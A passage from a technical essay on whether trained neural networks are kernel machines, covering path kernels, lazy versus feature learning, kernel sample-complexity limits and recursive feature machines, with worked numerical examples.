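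Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, tried to recover a single machine by moving the size of $\ell_i'$ inside the kernel. If $\ell_i'$ keeps the same sign throughout training, the weight left outside is $+1$ or $-1$ for every query. They also included a penalty on the last layer's weights, which makes the initial function's contribution decay exponentially. But Bell and colleagues object that the new similarity function is not symmetric. If the network fits example 1 early in training and example 2 late, the similarity of 1 to 2 involves the errors on example 2, while the similarity of 2 to 1 involves the errors on example 1, and these errors generally differ.

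### Finite steps and the exact path kernel

To cover steps of finite size, Courtois and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum and proved that

$$f_K(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta_k\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i'(k)\,\Theta_k(x,x_i) + O\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta_k^2\Big)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. The error arises because the formula treats the output as a straight-line function of the parameters during each step. In the one-parameter model above, a first step with learning rate 0.1 moves $w$ from 0 to 0.2. The formula predicts an output of $-0.2$ at $x = -1$, but the true output is $-0.16$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error of the first step falls from 0.04 to 0.0004. Covering the same training time takes ten times as many steps, so the total error shrinks roughly in proportion to the learning rate.

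This bound is not always small. In one experiment, Courtois and colleagues took 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so the squared step sizes add up to 1. The true error may be much lower than the bound, because it also depends on the size of the gradients, which usually shrink as the fit improves.

Bell and colleagues removed the error. During one step the parameters move in a straight line from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$. The line's direction depends on the training gradients evaluated at $\theta_s$, but the query's gradient changes along the line, so they average it over the segment. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the dot product of this average with the movement is exactly the change in output. In the example, the gradient at $-1$ goes from $-1$ to $-0.6$ during the first step and averages $-0.8$. Multiplying by the movement of 0.2 gives $-0.16$, the correct output.

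The drawback is that an input's features depend on its role. As a training example, the input 1 has a gradient of 1 in that first step, but as a query it has an average gradient of 1.2. Bell and colleagues attach a hidden label to every input, marking it as a training point or a query, and let the feature map depend on that label. This makes the function symmetric and positive semi-definite, so it formally meets the definition of a kernel. Such a label would be odd in an ordinary kernel machine, where the similarity of two photographs does not depend on which one was in the training set.

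Their construction gives one kernel machine per training step. To merge these into a single machine, they require the derivative of the loss to stay the same throughout training. For classifiers, they meet this requirement by choosing which operations count as part of the network. A classifier's raw scores pass through a function called softmax, which turns them into probabilities, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the softmax and the logarithm count as the network's last layer, the loss is minus one of the network's outputs, so its derivative is $-1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others at every step. If the softmax and the logarithm count as part of the loss, the derivative changes as the fit improves and the merger fails, even though the network's predictions are the same.

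Counting log-softmax as a layer moves the information about how well the network fits each example from the weights into the kernel. With two classes, the gradient of the correct class's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability. This is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% confident, so examples that the network already fits have small feature vectors. Bell and colleagues note that the kernel then contains nearly all the information the network uses.

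A constant derivative is sufficient for merging the weights from separate training steps, but not necessary. Bell and colleagues say their argument breaks down for squared error, and mention linear regression as the simple case. But if a model is linear in its parameters, its tangent kernel never changes, so the weights can be added together under any differentiable loss. Squared error causes a problem when the features change during training.

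They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they set the last layer's weights to zero. Under these conditions the formula works well in practice. For a small ReLU network that sorted points into three clusters, the kernel's predictions on 100 test points matched the network's to within machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, they averaged the query's gradient over 200 points along each step. With one point per step, as in earlier versions of the path kernel, the kernel's predictions visibly disagreed with the network's.

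### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Training on random batches often involves other changes to the update rule. Momentum keeps a running average of past gradients. RMSprop rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, and Adam combines the two. Guo and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for each of these methods by approximating the random steps with a continuous random process and then averaging the output over the random choice of batches.

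| Training method | Change to the formula | Error in the average output |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | The tangent kernel follows a random path | Order $\eta$ |
| With momentum | An example's influence at one moment carries into later steps and fades exponentially, so the kernel compares gradients from different times | Order $\eta$ |
| RMSprop | Parameters with a history of large gradients count for less in the dot product | Order $\eta$ |
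| Adam | Both of the above | Order $\sqrt{\eta}$ |

For a learning rate of 0.0001, $\sqrt{\eta}$ is 0.01, a hundred times $\eta$. The theorems do not give the constants that multiply these orders, so the actual errors could be larger or smaller. The results for RMSprop and Adam also assume that the settings controlling their running averages approach 1 as the learning rate shrinks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice Adam's momentum setting is a fixed constant such as 0.9.

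All four theorems exclude ReLU networks, because the proofs require the output to vary smoothly with the parameters. A ReLU network satisfies this only within regions of parameter space, and training may cross the boundaries between them repeatedly. The exclusion seems more like a gap in the proofs than a failure of the formula, since Bell and colleagues got their close matches with ReLU networks. *ExPLAIND* (2025) follows the common convention of assigning the gradient a suitable value at the ReLU's kink.

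Moreover, a deployed network comes from a single training run rather than an average over batches. *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, 2026) bounds how far a single run can stray from that average. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$ and grows exponentially with training time. For plain stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate, the difference between one run and the average can therefore exceed the error in the formula for the average.

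In *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) worked out the parts of the error of order $\eta$. One part again compares the gradients at the query and at each training example, but gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply. They call this a curvature-induced kernel, but it need not be a kernel in the strict sense. A neural network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, and the function is then not guaranteed to be positive semi-definite.

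Random batches add another term to the average output, which depends on how much the gradient varies between batches and on how the output at the query curves as the parameters move. This term grows as the batches get smaller, and it is not a weighted sum of similarities between the query and the training examples. So under stochastic gradient descent, the average output has the kernel form only to first order in the learning rate. Bell and colleagues need no such term because they follow the actual steps of one run, and averaging the query's gradient along each step already accounts for the curvature of the output. Their approach extends to random batches if each step's sum runs over the examples in its batch.

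### Does the kernel form imply brittleness?

The simplest test of the step from theorem to brittleness is the model $f(x) = wx$, trained on the pair (1, 2) from $w = 0$. With half the squared error, gradient flow gives $w(t) = 2(1 - e^{-t})$. The tangent kernel is the linear kernel $xx'$ throughout. The path kernel between a query $x$ and the training input 1 is $Tx$, and the remaining terms are

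$$a_1 = \frac{2(1 - e^{-T})}{T}, \qquad b = 0$$

Neither $a_1$ nor $b$ depends on the query here, so the model is a kernel machine even by the strict definition. After training for $T = 10$, the weight $a_1$ is almost exactly 0.2, the path kernel at $x = 100$ is 1,000, and the prediction is 199.99. The prediction approaches 200 with further training. The model is still a kernel machine when trained in finite steps, because Courtois and colleagues show that their discrete formula has no error term for linear regression.

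The only training example is 99 units from this query, yet the prediction is 100 times the training label and is correct if the true relationship is $y = 2x$. The linear kernel does not behave as Domingos expects kernel estimators to, unlike the width-1 Gaussian kernel from the two-point example, whose predictions fall to almost zero away from the data.

Courtois and colleagues draw a more careful conclusion in one passage, where they write that networks have "no reason to extrapolate well" far from their training data. This claims only that the theorem offers no guarantee, which is correct. Elsewhere they go further and take the theorem to imply that gradient descent can only interpolate the training data, which the linear example contradicts if interpolating means estimating from nearby points. (They also tested networks on filling in shapes, and some learned a rule that worked on unfamiliar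 cases while others did not.)

The kernel form implies that if the gradient at a query is orthogonal to every training gradient throughout gradient flow, the output at that query never changes from its initial value. For example, if the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ starts from zero weights and is trained on the input (1, 0) with label 2, it predicts 200 at (100, 0) but 0 at (0, 1), even though (0, 1) is only 1.4 units from the training input. Guo and colleagues build a theorem about generalisation error on the same idea.

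### Which training examples does a prediction draw on?

The best reply on behalf of the theorem is that it was never needed as a verdict on extrapolation, because it shows where a prediction comes from. The integral form splits any output into the initial function and one term per training example:

$$c_i(x) = -\int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

These contributions add up exactly to the change that training made at $x$. Computing them doesn't involve dividing by the path kernel, so they avoid the problem with the $a_i$. Domingos argued that the path kernel gives the right space for finding training examples similar to a query, where earlier methods had used ordinary distance. According to Bell's thesis, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the wish to decompose predictions this way also motivated the exact path kernel. *ExPLAIND* extends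 the decomposition to AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step. With AdamW, a strict kernel would still need separate features for training points and queries, but the attribution doesn't require a strict kernel.

The resulting measure of similarity can differ from ordinary distance. In the three-cluster problem, Bell and colleagues found that kernel values were not proportional to an example's distance from the query, and that some examples near the boundaries between classes counted slightly more than others in their class. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to tell which side of a line a point lies on. Most of the training points closest to a query under the network's final tangent kernel had the same label as the query. When they trained the same network to separate a disc from a circle around it, the points nearest a query under the kernel were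 similar to those nearest by ordinary distance.

Computing the contributions requires a record of the training run. A final weight of $w = 2$ in the linear model could have come from the pair (1, 2), from (2, 4) or from a thousand points on the same line, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. Bell and colleagues saved the digit network's parameters at every training step and recomputed the gradient for every training example at each step. This is feasible for a small network but takes a great deal of computation and storage for a large one.

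An example's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. If we train $f(x) = wx$ on two copies of (1, 2), each copy contributes 100 to the prediction of 200 at $x = 100$. If we delete one copy and retrain, the prediction is still 200, because the other copy alone brings $w$ to the same value. In the original run with a single copy, that example contributes all 200, and this attribution is correct whether or not 200 is the right answer.

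## What can feature learning do that a fixed kernel cannot?

Domingos's formula holds however much the tangent kernel changes during training, but networks can behave very differently depending on how much it changes. In lazy training, the parameters move so little that the kernel stays almost constant, so the random starting weights determine which inputs count as similar. In feature learning, the kernel changes substantially, and similarity also depends on the training data.

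### How the starting scale decides between them

The smallest network that can train in both ways is $f(x) = uvx$, with two weights $u$ and $v$. Its gradient is $(vx, ux)$, so its tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x') = (u^2+v^2)\,xx'$$

Suppose we train the model on the single pair (1, 2). If we start from $u = v = 0.1$, gradient flow keeps the two weights equal and brings both to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The factor $u^2+v^2$ grows from 0.02 to 4, a 200-fold change. If we instead start from $u = v = 10$ and subtract the initial output, the model becomes $(uv - 100)x$, and $uv$ only has to rise from 100 to 102. Each weight moves by about 0.1, and the factor grows from 200 to 204, or 2%. Without the subtraction, $uv$ would have to fall from 100 to 2, and the kernel would shrink fifty-fold.

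Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derived a general criterion. For squared loss, training is lazy if

$$\kappa = |f_0 - y|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f_0\|}{\|\nabla f_0\|^2} \ll 1$$

where the derivatives are with respect to the parameters. In the example the second derivative has size 1, so $\kappa$ is about 100 for the small start and 0.01 for the large one. For the large start without the subtraction it is 0.49, which is too big for lazy training. Multiplying a model's output by a constant $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$, provided that the initial output is zero. Chizat and colleagues proved that over any fixed training time the scaled model then stays within order $1/\alpha$ of its linearisation. Nothing in this argument requires a wide network, or even a neural network.

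Both runs of the example end at the same function, $2x$, because with one input coordinate the kernel can change only in size. The model $f(x) = u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2$ has two input coordinates, and its kernel has a separate factor for each, so the kernel's shape can change too. We train this model on the single input (1, 0.5) with label 2.

| All weights start at | Kernel factors before | Kernel factors after | Final function | Prediction at (0, 1) |
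|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, initial output subtracted | 200 and 200 | 203 and 202 | $1.60x_1 + 0.80x_2$ | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 3.86 and 0.28 | $1.93x_1 + 0.14x_2$ | 0.14 |

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to its partner, so the weights on the first coordinate, which is larger in the training input, grow faster and the gap widens. If the true label is $2x_1$, training from a small start nearly recovers the rule from one example. If the label depends on both coordinates, training from a small start nearly discards the second without any evidence that it is irrelevant, and the network will do badly on inputs where that coordinate matters. Feature learning therefore generalizes differently from lazy training on such inputs, and can do worse.

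Chizat and colleagues tested how the scale of the starting weights affects a network on a task where learning features ought to help. A network with three hidden neurons generated the labels, and a larger network of the same kind was trained on them. In two dimensions with small starting weights, the larger network's neurons aligned with the three that had generated the labels. With large starting weights, they hardly moved, though the network still fitted the training set. In 100 dimensions with 1,000 examples, test error rose with the starting scale until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

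### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

The wide network in the second section divides the sum over its $m$ neurons by $\sqrt{m}$, and each weight then moves by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The mean-field scaling instead divides the sum by $m$ and makes the learning rate $m$ times larger. The derivative with respect to each weight is then about $1/m$, but the larger learning rate cancels this, so each weight moves by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. With 10,000 neurons, weights that moved by roughly 0.01 under the first scaling move by roughly 1 under the mean-field scaling. The total change in the output stays finite, as before.

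In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified all scalings in which the weight sizes and learning rate are powers of the width $m$. They define feature learning by how much the last hidden layer's activations change during training, which is about $m^{-r}$ for some exponent $r$. As the network widens, this change vanishes under the NTK scaling, where $r = 1/2$, but not under the mean-field scaling, where $r = 0$. They proved that if a network's values stay bounded and change during training, its infinite-width limit either learns features ($r = 0$) or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel ($r > 0$), but not both.

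The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. The activation must be nonlinear because in the linear network $f(x) = uvx$, training only $u$ changes the hidden activation $ux$ but not the kernel $v^2xx'$.

Great width alone doesn't turn a network into a kernel machine. Under the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to $1/m$ as the width $m$ grows to keep training stable, and the infinite-width limit is then a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu proposed a different scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, which lets every layer change as much as it can without making training unstable. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) studies the same scaling in infinitely deep networks.

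They compared the NTK and feature-learning limits on two tasks. In the first, a network called Word2Vec learned a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. The vectors stayed essentially random in the NTK limit, but in the feature-learning limit they separated the names of American cities from those of states. The second task was to tell apart five unfamiliar handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. A linear network in the feature-learning limit beat the kernels of ReLU networks, which suggests that learned features helped more than nonlinearity did. On both tasks, the performance of finite networks rose toward that of the feature-learning limit as they widened. But the feature-learning limits in these experiments were for linear networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a modern language model, because the computation needed to find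 the limit for nonlinear networks can grow exponentially with the number of training steps.

### Finding one hidden direction

Theorists can also calculate how many fewer training examples feature learning needs than a fixed kernel. Suppose an input $x$ has $d = 1{,}000$ coordinates, but its label depends on only one direction. The label is $t^3 - 3t$, where $t = \theta \cdot x$ and $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length 1. If $\theta$ were known, this would be an easy one-dimensional problem, so the main difficulty is finding $\theta$.

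A kernel is rotation-invariant if rotating both inputs together leaves their similarity unchanged. The Gaussian kernel has this property, and so does the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with the usual Gaussian starting weights. Such a kernel treats all directions the same, so in effect it has to be able to fit the same cubic along every direction at once. That requires fitting every cubic term, and with 1,000 variables there are $1000 \times 1001 \times 1002 / 6$, or about $1.7 \times 10^8$.

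A kernel machine with $n$ training examples is a linear combination of the $n$ functions $K(x, x_i)$, which span at most $n$ dimensions. The space of cubics here has about $1.7 \times 10^8$ dimensions. With a million examples and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a kernel machine can therefore capture on average at most about 0.6% of the variation in a cubic whose direction is random.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved that no kernel method of this type can do better than a constant prediction on the cubic target unless the number of examples is close to $d^3$, here a billion. More generally, with between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$ examples, these methods can fit polynomials only up to degree $\ell$. The near-linear behaviour of kernels described in the second section is the case $\ell = 1$.

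The theorem describes the limit of large $d$, and explicit bounds can be very loose. The bound in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) comes to less than one example for a cubic in 1,000 dimensions. Simulations are more informative. With only 30 or 50 dimensions, the linearised networks of Ghorbani and colleagues failed to beat a constant prediction on a sum of such cubics, one for each coordinate. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) establishes a similar barrier for a wide range of input distributions beyond spheres, even when the labels contain no noise.

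A network can align its neurons' weights with $\theta$, but it learns slowly at first because a random direction in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap of only about 0.03 with $\theta$. For this target, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to the square of the overlap, about 0.001. A network that uses each example once therefore needs about $d^2$ examples.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) showed that reusing the same examples removes most of this difficulty. The first step on an example shifts a neuron's weights by an amount that depends on the label $y$. On the second step, the neuron's response to that example therefore depends on $y$, so the update contains a nonlinear function of $y$, such as its square. The square of $t^3 - 3t$ has a component proportional to $t^2 - 1$, and the gradient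 from this component is proportional to the overlap itself, 0.03, which is much easier to detect.

| Method | Examples needed for the cubic | For $d = 1{,}000$, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant fixed kernel | about $d^3$ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Network, each example used once | about $d^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Network, examples reused | about $d$ | 1,000 |

No method could succeed with many fewer than $d$ examples, because $\theta$ has $d$ unknown coordinates. The last row holds for a polynomial of any fixed degree, but only when the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, and the label depends on exactly one direction. The proof also trains the first layer before the second and uses specially constructed activations, and the constants missing from the table depend on the polynomial's degree. Ordinary training may not need all these restrictions.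 In an experiment on the same cubic, a standard ReLU network with 1,024 neurons reached low test error with roughly $d$ examples when training reused them, but failed to find the direction even with more than $d^2$ examples when training used each one only once.

Some targets are also hard for kernels that are not rotation invariant. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) considers polynomials built up in layers, with randomly chosen weights. A deep network can learn them from a number of examples that grows as a power of $d$, whereas every kernel method needs a number that grows faster than any fixed power of $d$. The random choice matters because someone who knew the target in advance could build it into the kernel.

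### When the advantage shrinks

A kernel needs only about $d$ examples to learn a linear target, so feature learning can improve little on it. Some non-polynomial targets are hard for networks because no transformation of the labels brings out a linear or quadratic component. If the lowest degree that any transformation can bring out is 4, the guarantee of Lee, Oko and colleagues requires about $d^3$ examples instead of about $d$.

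The distribution of the inputs matters even more for real data. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied labels that depend on $d_0$ of the $d$ directions, where the inputs have variance $r^2$ along those directions and 1 along the rest. They proved that a rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the dimension were

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max(d_0,\; d/r^2)$$

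With $d = 1{,}024$ and $d_0 = 16$, if the inputs vary equally in all directions, the effective dimension is 1,024 and learning a cubic requires about a billion examples. If the 16 relevant directions have 64 times the variance of the others, the effective dimension is 16 and about 4,000 examples are enough, again ignoring constants. The kernel still favours no direction, so this reduction comes from the inputs' greater variance in the relevant directions.

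This may be why fixed kernels do reasonably well on photographs, where both the inputs and the labels depend mostly on coarse patterns of light and dark. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On the original images, two-layer networks and their kernels had similar accuracy. When they added noise to the fine detail, which makes the inputs vary more equally in all directions, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the networks'. In another test, on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they replaced the coarse patterns with noise, leaving only fine detail to learn from, and the kernels again fell behind. The first test altered training and test images alike, so it measured how well each method learned a harder problem, not how robust it was to a shift between training and test data.

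### Gaps on image tasks

Chizat and colleagues measured how much worse standard image networks perform under lazy training. They widened two such networks and trained each on CIFAR-10 twice, first in the ordinary way and then with the output multiplied by ten million to make the network effectively linear in its parameters.

| Network | Ordinary: training accuracy | Ordinary: test accuracy | Linearised: training accuracy | Linearised: test accuracy |
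|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points overstate the value of feature learning. The linearised networks didn't fit even their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned problem that gradient descent solves very slowly. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, and a method with random, untrained features that reached 84.2%. The better of the two ordinary networks is about 7 points ahead of the random-feature method. Fixed features can therefore achieve much of the accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, though these two architectures evidently don't start training with good ones.

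The gap also seems to grow as tasks get harder. In a reply to a comment on the forum post discussed below, its author described a study that compared finite networks with kernel regression using the networks' own initial kernels. The kernels were less accurate than the networks by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap without closing it.

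The kernel can start to change very early in training. In the feature-learning limit of Yang and Hu, a single training step changes the hidden activations by an amount that does not vanish with width. In the model $f(x) = uvx$ with equal weights, the kernel's factor is always twice the output at $x = 1$. By the time this output reaches half its label of 2, the factor has already grown 100-fold.

Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the tangent kernels of small networks during training and found that they developed a structure reflecting the classes, so that inputs with the same label became more similar under the kernel. Across several architectures, the kernels' agreement with an ideal kernel based only on the labels tracked the progress of training. This fits the idea that networks learn their own measure of similarity, but a kernel that groups the training classes well may not suit inputs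 from elsewhere. Some kernel methods also adapt their kernel to the data, so a comparison with fixed kernels doesn't show what kernel machines in general can do.

### The Alignment Forum exchange

Much of this argument also took place on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, posted no later than May 2021, argues from Yang and Hu's results that the NTK and Gaussian-process limits leave out feature learning, which is essential. Trained networks contain neurons that respond to curves, elements of grammar or cats. In the NTK limit, the functions that individual neurons compute don't change, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist before training, which is extremely unlikely. In the Gaussian-process limit, fitting the labels doesn't change the distribution of those functions either.

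A commenter objected that a feature might be spread over many neurons, so that each neuron's change could vanish while some combination of them changed noticeably. The poster eventually agreed that such combinations exist, and the network's output is an obvious example. St-Arnaud and colleagues later observed such a combined change in wide networks. But the NTK still doesn't model feature learning, because the tangent kernel stays the same however one combines the neurons, and in this limit the kernel determines what the network can learn next.

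The same commenter pointed out that training on one task could still help with another by giving the network a better starting function. The poster then withdrew the claim that the NTK cannot transfer anything and called the transfer minimal. An example with a linear kernel shows why. Suppose training on an old task has produced $x_1 + x_2$, and the new task provides one example, the input (1, 0). If its label is 1, the model doesn't change and predicts 1 at (0, 1), which is right if the new rule is the same as the old. If the new rule is $-(x_1 + x_2)$, the label is $-1$ and the model becomes $-x_1 + x_2$. It still predicts 1 at (0, 1), where the correct answer is $-1$, and a model that started from zero would have been closer. Both tasks depend on the feature $x_1 + x_2$, but the kernel machine carries over only the old function. Yang and Hu proved that if the last layer is replaced for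 the new task, as is common, training on the old task brings no benefit in the NTK limit.

Another objection was that random initialisation might itself favour simple functions, which would explain good predictions without any feature learning. The poster replied that existing proofs show that the functions random weights often produce are simple, but don't show that random weights often produce every simple function. A method that could learn only linear functions would satisfy the first claim but not the second. The commenter accepted the distinction. The poster suspected, but could not prove, that the NTK neglects many simple functions. The cubic target above is one simple function that a fixed kernel needs far more data to learn than a network does.

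A further reply cited experiments in which researchers deleted connections from a large random network and found a subnetwork that performed as well as a trained network. Car detectors may therefore be present from the start, but searching for the right subnetwork is itself a powerful form of training, because the number of possible subnetworks grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The NTK limit involves no such search. It weights all the random features together, so a few useful ones among an enormous number of others would have little influence on the kernel.

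The commenter who raised the point about combinations also asked whether feature learning should then fade as networks grow. The poster answered that practitioners usually make networks deeper as well as wider, and that the kernel becomes fixed only when depth is small relative to width. According to Yang and Hu's classification, a wider network keeps learning features even at a fixed depth if its starting weights and learning rates scale suitably with width.

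## Can a kernel machine that learns its kernel close the gap?

A fixed kernel needs far more data than a network when the labels depend on a few directions that the kernel doesn't favour. But a kernel machine can learn from the data which directions matter. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm that does this, called the recursive feature machine (RFM).

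### Learning a distance from gradients

An RFM measures the distance between inputs with a symmetric matrix $M$:

$$\|x-x'\|_M^2 = (x-x')^{T} M\, (x-x')$$

It starts with the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance, and fits a kernel machine $f$ to the training data. It then replaces $M$ with the average gradient outer product of $f$,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{T}$$

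and repeats both steps. These gradients are with respect to the input, unlike those in the tangent kernel. Each diagonal entry of $M$ is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one input coordinate, so coordinates that strongly affect the output count for more in the next round. Some versions take the square root of the matrix. *xRFM* (2025), a version for tabular data, keeps whichever round predicts best on held-out examples.

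Suppose we fit the label $x_1$ on the four training inputs $(\pm1, \pm1)$ with the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|_M^2/2}$. The first fit has gradient $(0.31, -0.24)$ at $(1, 1)$, so it depends on $x_2$ even though the label doesn't. When we average the outer product of the gradient with itself over the four points, the off-diagonal entries cancel. The table shows how the diagonal entries and the prediction at $(1, 101)$ change. This point is the training input $(1, 1)$ with 100 added to $x_2$, so the correct prediction is 1.

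| Updates of $M$ | Entry for $x_1$ | Entry for $x_2$ | Prediction at (1, 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.0029 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.000008 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.73 | below $10^{-10}$ | 1.00 |

The first entry settles near 0.41 and the second goes to zero, so $M$ approaches a multiple of diag(1, 0). A shift of 100 in $x_2$ then doesn't change the prediction. This doesn't help along $x_1$, where the kernel is still Gaussian. At (5, 1), the final model predicts about 0.06 instead of 5.

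Now suppose that $x_2$ never varies in training. The inputs are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, with labels $-1$ and 1, and the true rule is $x_1 + x_2$. By symmetry, the fitted function has zero slope in $x_2$ at both inputs, so a single update sets the second entry of $M$ to exactly zero. At (1, 100) the model predicts 1, but the answer is 101. The original Gaussian kernel is also wrong there, predicting 0, but the point's similarity to both training inputs is practically zero under that kernel, which could alert a user. The learned distance between (1, 100) and the training input (1, 0) is zero, so that warning is lost. An entry of $M$ can be zero because the coordinate is irrelevant or because it never varied in training.

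A third possibility is that a coordinate predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to one corner of photographs of trucks and planes, and the star's colour indicated the class. An RFM trained on 553 such images had 100% training accuracy throughout, while its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as $M$ came to emphasise the star's pixels. The test images also had the star, so the perfect test score is not evidence that the model could recognise a truck without one.

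They found a similar problem in a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. Its gradient outer product highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by less than 4%, but replacing the eyes reduced it by 27%, to slightly above chance.

### How RFMs compare with networks

On a benchmark of 121 tabular datasets, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for neural networks. They took 40 minutes to train, while the networks took 5 hours. But the same kernel without a learned matrix reached 83.8%, so learning the matrix accounts for only about a quarter of the accuracy lead over networks.

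Modular arithmetic is a better test of learned features. One such task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 61. The input represents each number as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The pair (3, 5) is then as far in Euclidean distance from (4, 4), which has the same sum, as from (10, 20), which doesn't. Networks often fit all their training examples on such tasks long before they get any test examples right, a delay known as grokking.

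In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues showed that RFMs do the same. Training error was zero in every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising sharply to 100%. During the delay, $M$ steadily developed blocks whose entries are constant along each diagonal, with the diagonals wrapping round at the edges. With such blocks, the similarity of two pairs depends on sums or differences of their numbers modulo 61.

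Networks trained on the same tasks developed the same kind of blocks in their first-layer weights. To test whether this structure matters, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random matrices that had the same block structure. An ordinary Gaussian kernel machine could then learn the task with its kernel fixed, and networks learned it much faster than they had from the original inputs. So the fixed kernel had failed earlier because the way it measured distance between inputs was wrong for the task.

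They also argue that RFMs and networks compute the same function outside the training domain, where the input vectors contain numbers other than 0 and 1. Infinitely many functions solve the original task, so the data alone cannot explain such agreement. They prove that a kernel machine whose matrices have suitable blocks implements an algorithm based on Fourier transforms, which earlier studies had attributed to networks. But the proof uses a separate matrix for each possible answer and assumes training on every pair, whereas an RFM learns a single matrix from part of the data.

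A very small change to the training set can change what an RFM learns. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained an RFM on addition modulo 61 with every pair except the 61 of the form $(a, a)$. It got none of the held-out pairs right. When they removed one more training pair at random, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to 98%.

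In the full training set, every pair $(a, b)$ appeared alongside its mirror image $(b, a)$. The matrix learned only this symmetry, so the model could get a new pair right only if the mirror image was in the training data. A pair like (7, 7) is its own mirror image, so nothing in the training data helped with it. Removing one pair broke the symmetry, but removing mirror-image pairs together left accuracy near zero. With a different kernel, removing 100 random pairs raised accuracy only to 62%. This is the same failure as in the two-input example, but it is less obvious because every number appeared many times in training.

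### Where the learned distance falls short

Theory now explains part of the RFM's success. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that even when the first kernel fit captures only the simpler, low-degree part of a target, the fit's gradients can reveal all the directions on which the target depends. The next round can then concentrate on those directions. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses a linear version, in which the sequence of matrices also depends on label noise and regularisation.

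Label noise is a serious weakness of RFMs. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, corrupted some of the training labels in modular arithmetic. With 32% of the labels wrong, networks still scored above 80% on test data, but RFMs scored 68 percentage points lower. Pasternak then took the first-layer features of a network trained with 16% noise and used them in an ordinary kernel machine, which reached nearly perfect accuracy at every noise level and beat the network. At the higher noise levels, this comparison favors the kernel machine because its features came from cleaner labels, but a kernel machine using features learned at 32% noise also beat the RFM by a wide margin. Kernel machines can evidently learn from noisy labels if they have good features, which the RFM's update failed to find.

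RFMs also did worse than networks when some training pairs appeared more often than others, and in six of seven tests that left out a whole category of pairs. On average, a modified RFM that transforms the labels before each fit closed 64% of the gap under noise. With a more compact encoding of the numbers, even a kernel machine using the network's first-layer features did worse than the network, so part of the network's advantage came from its later layers.

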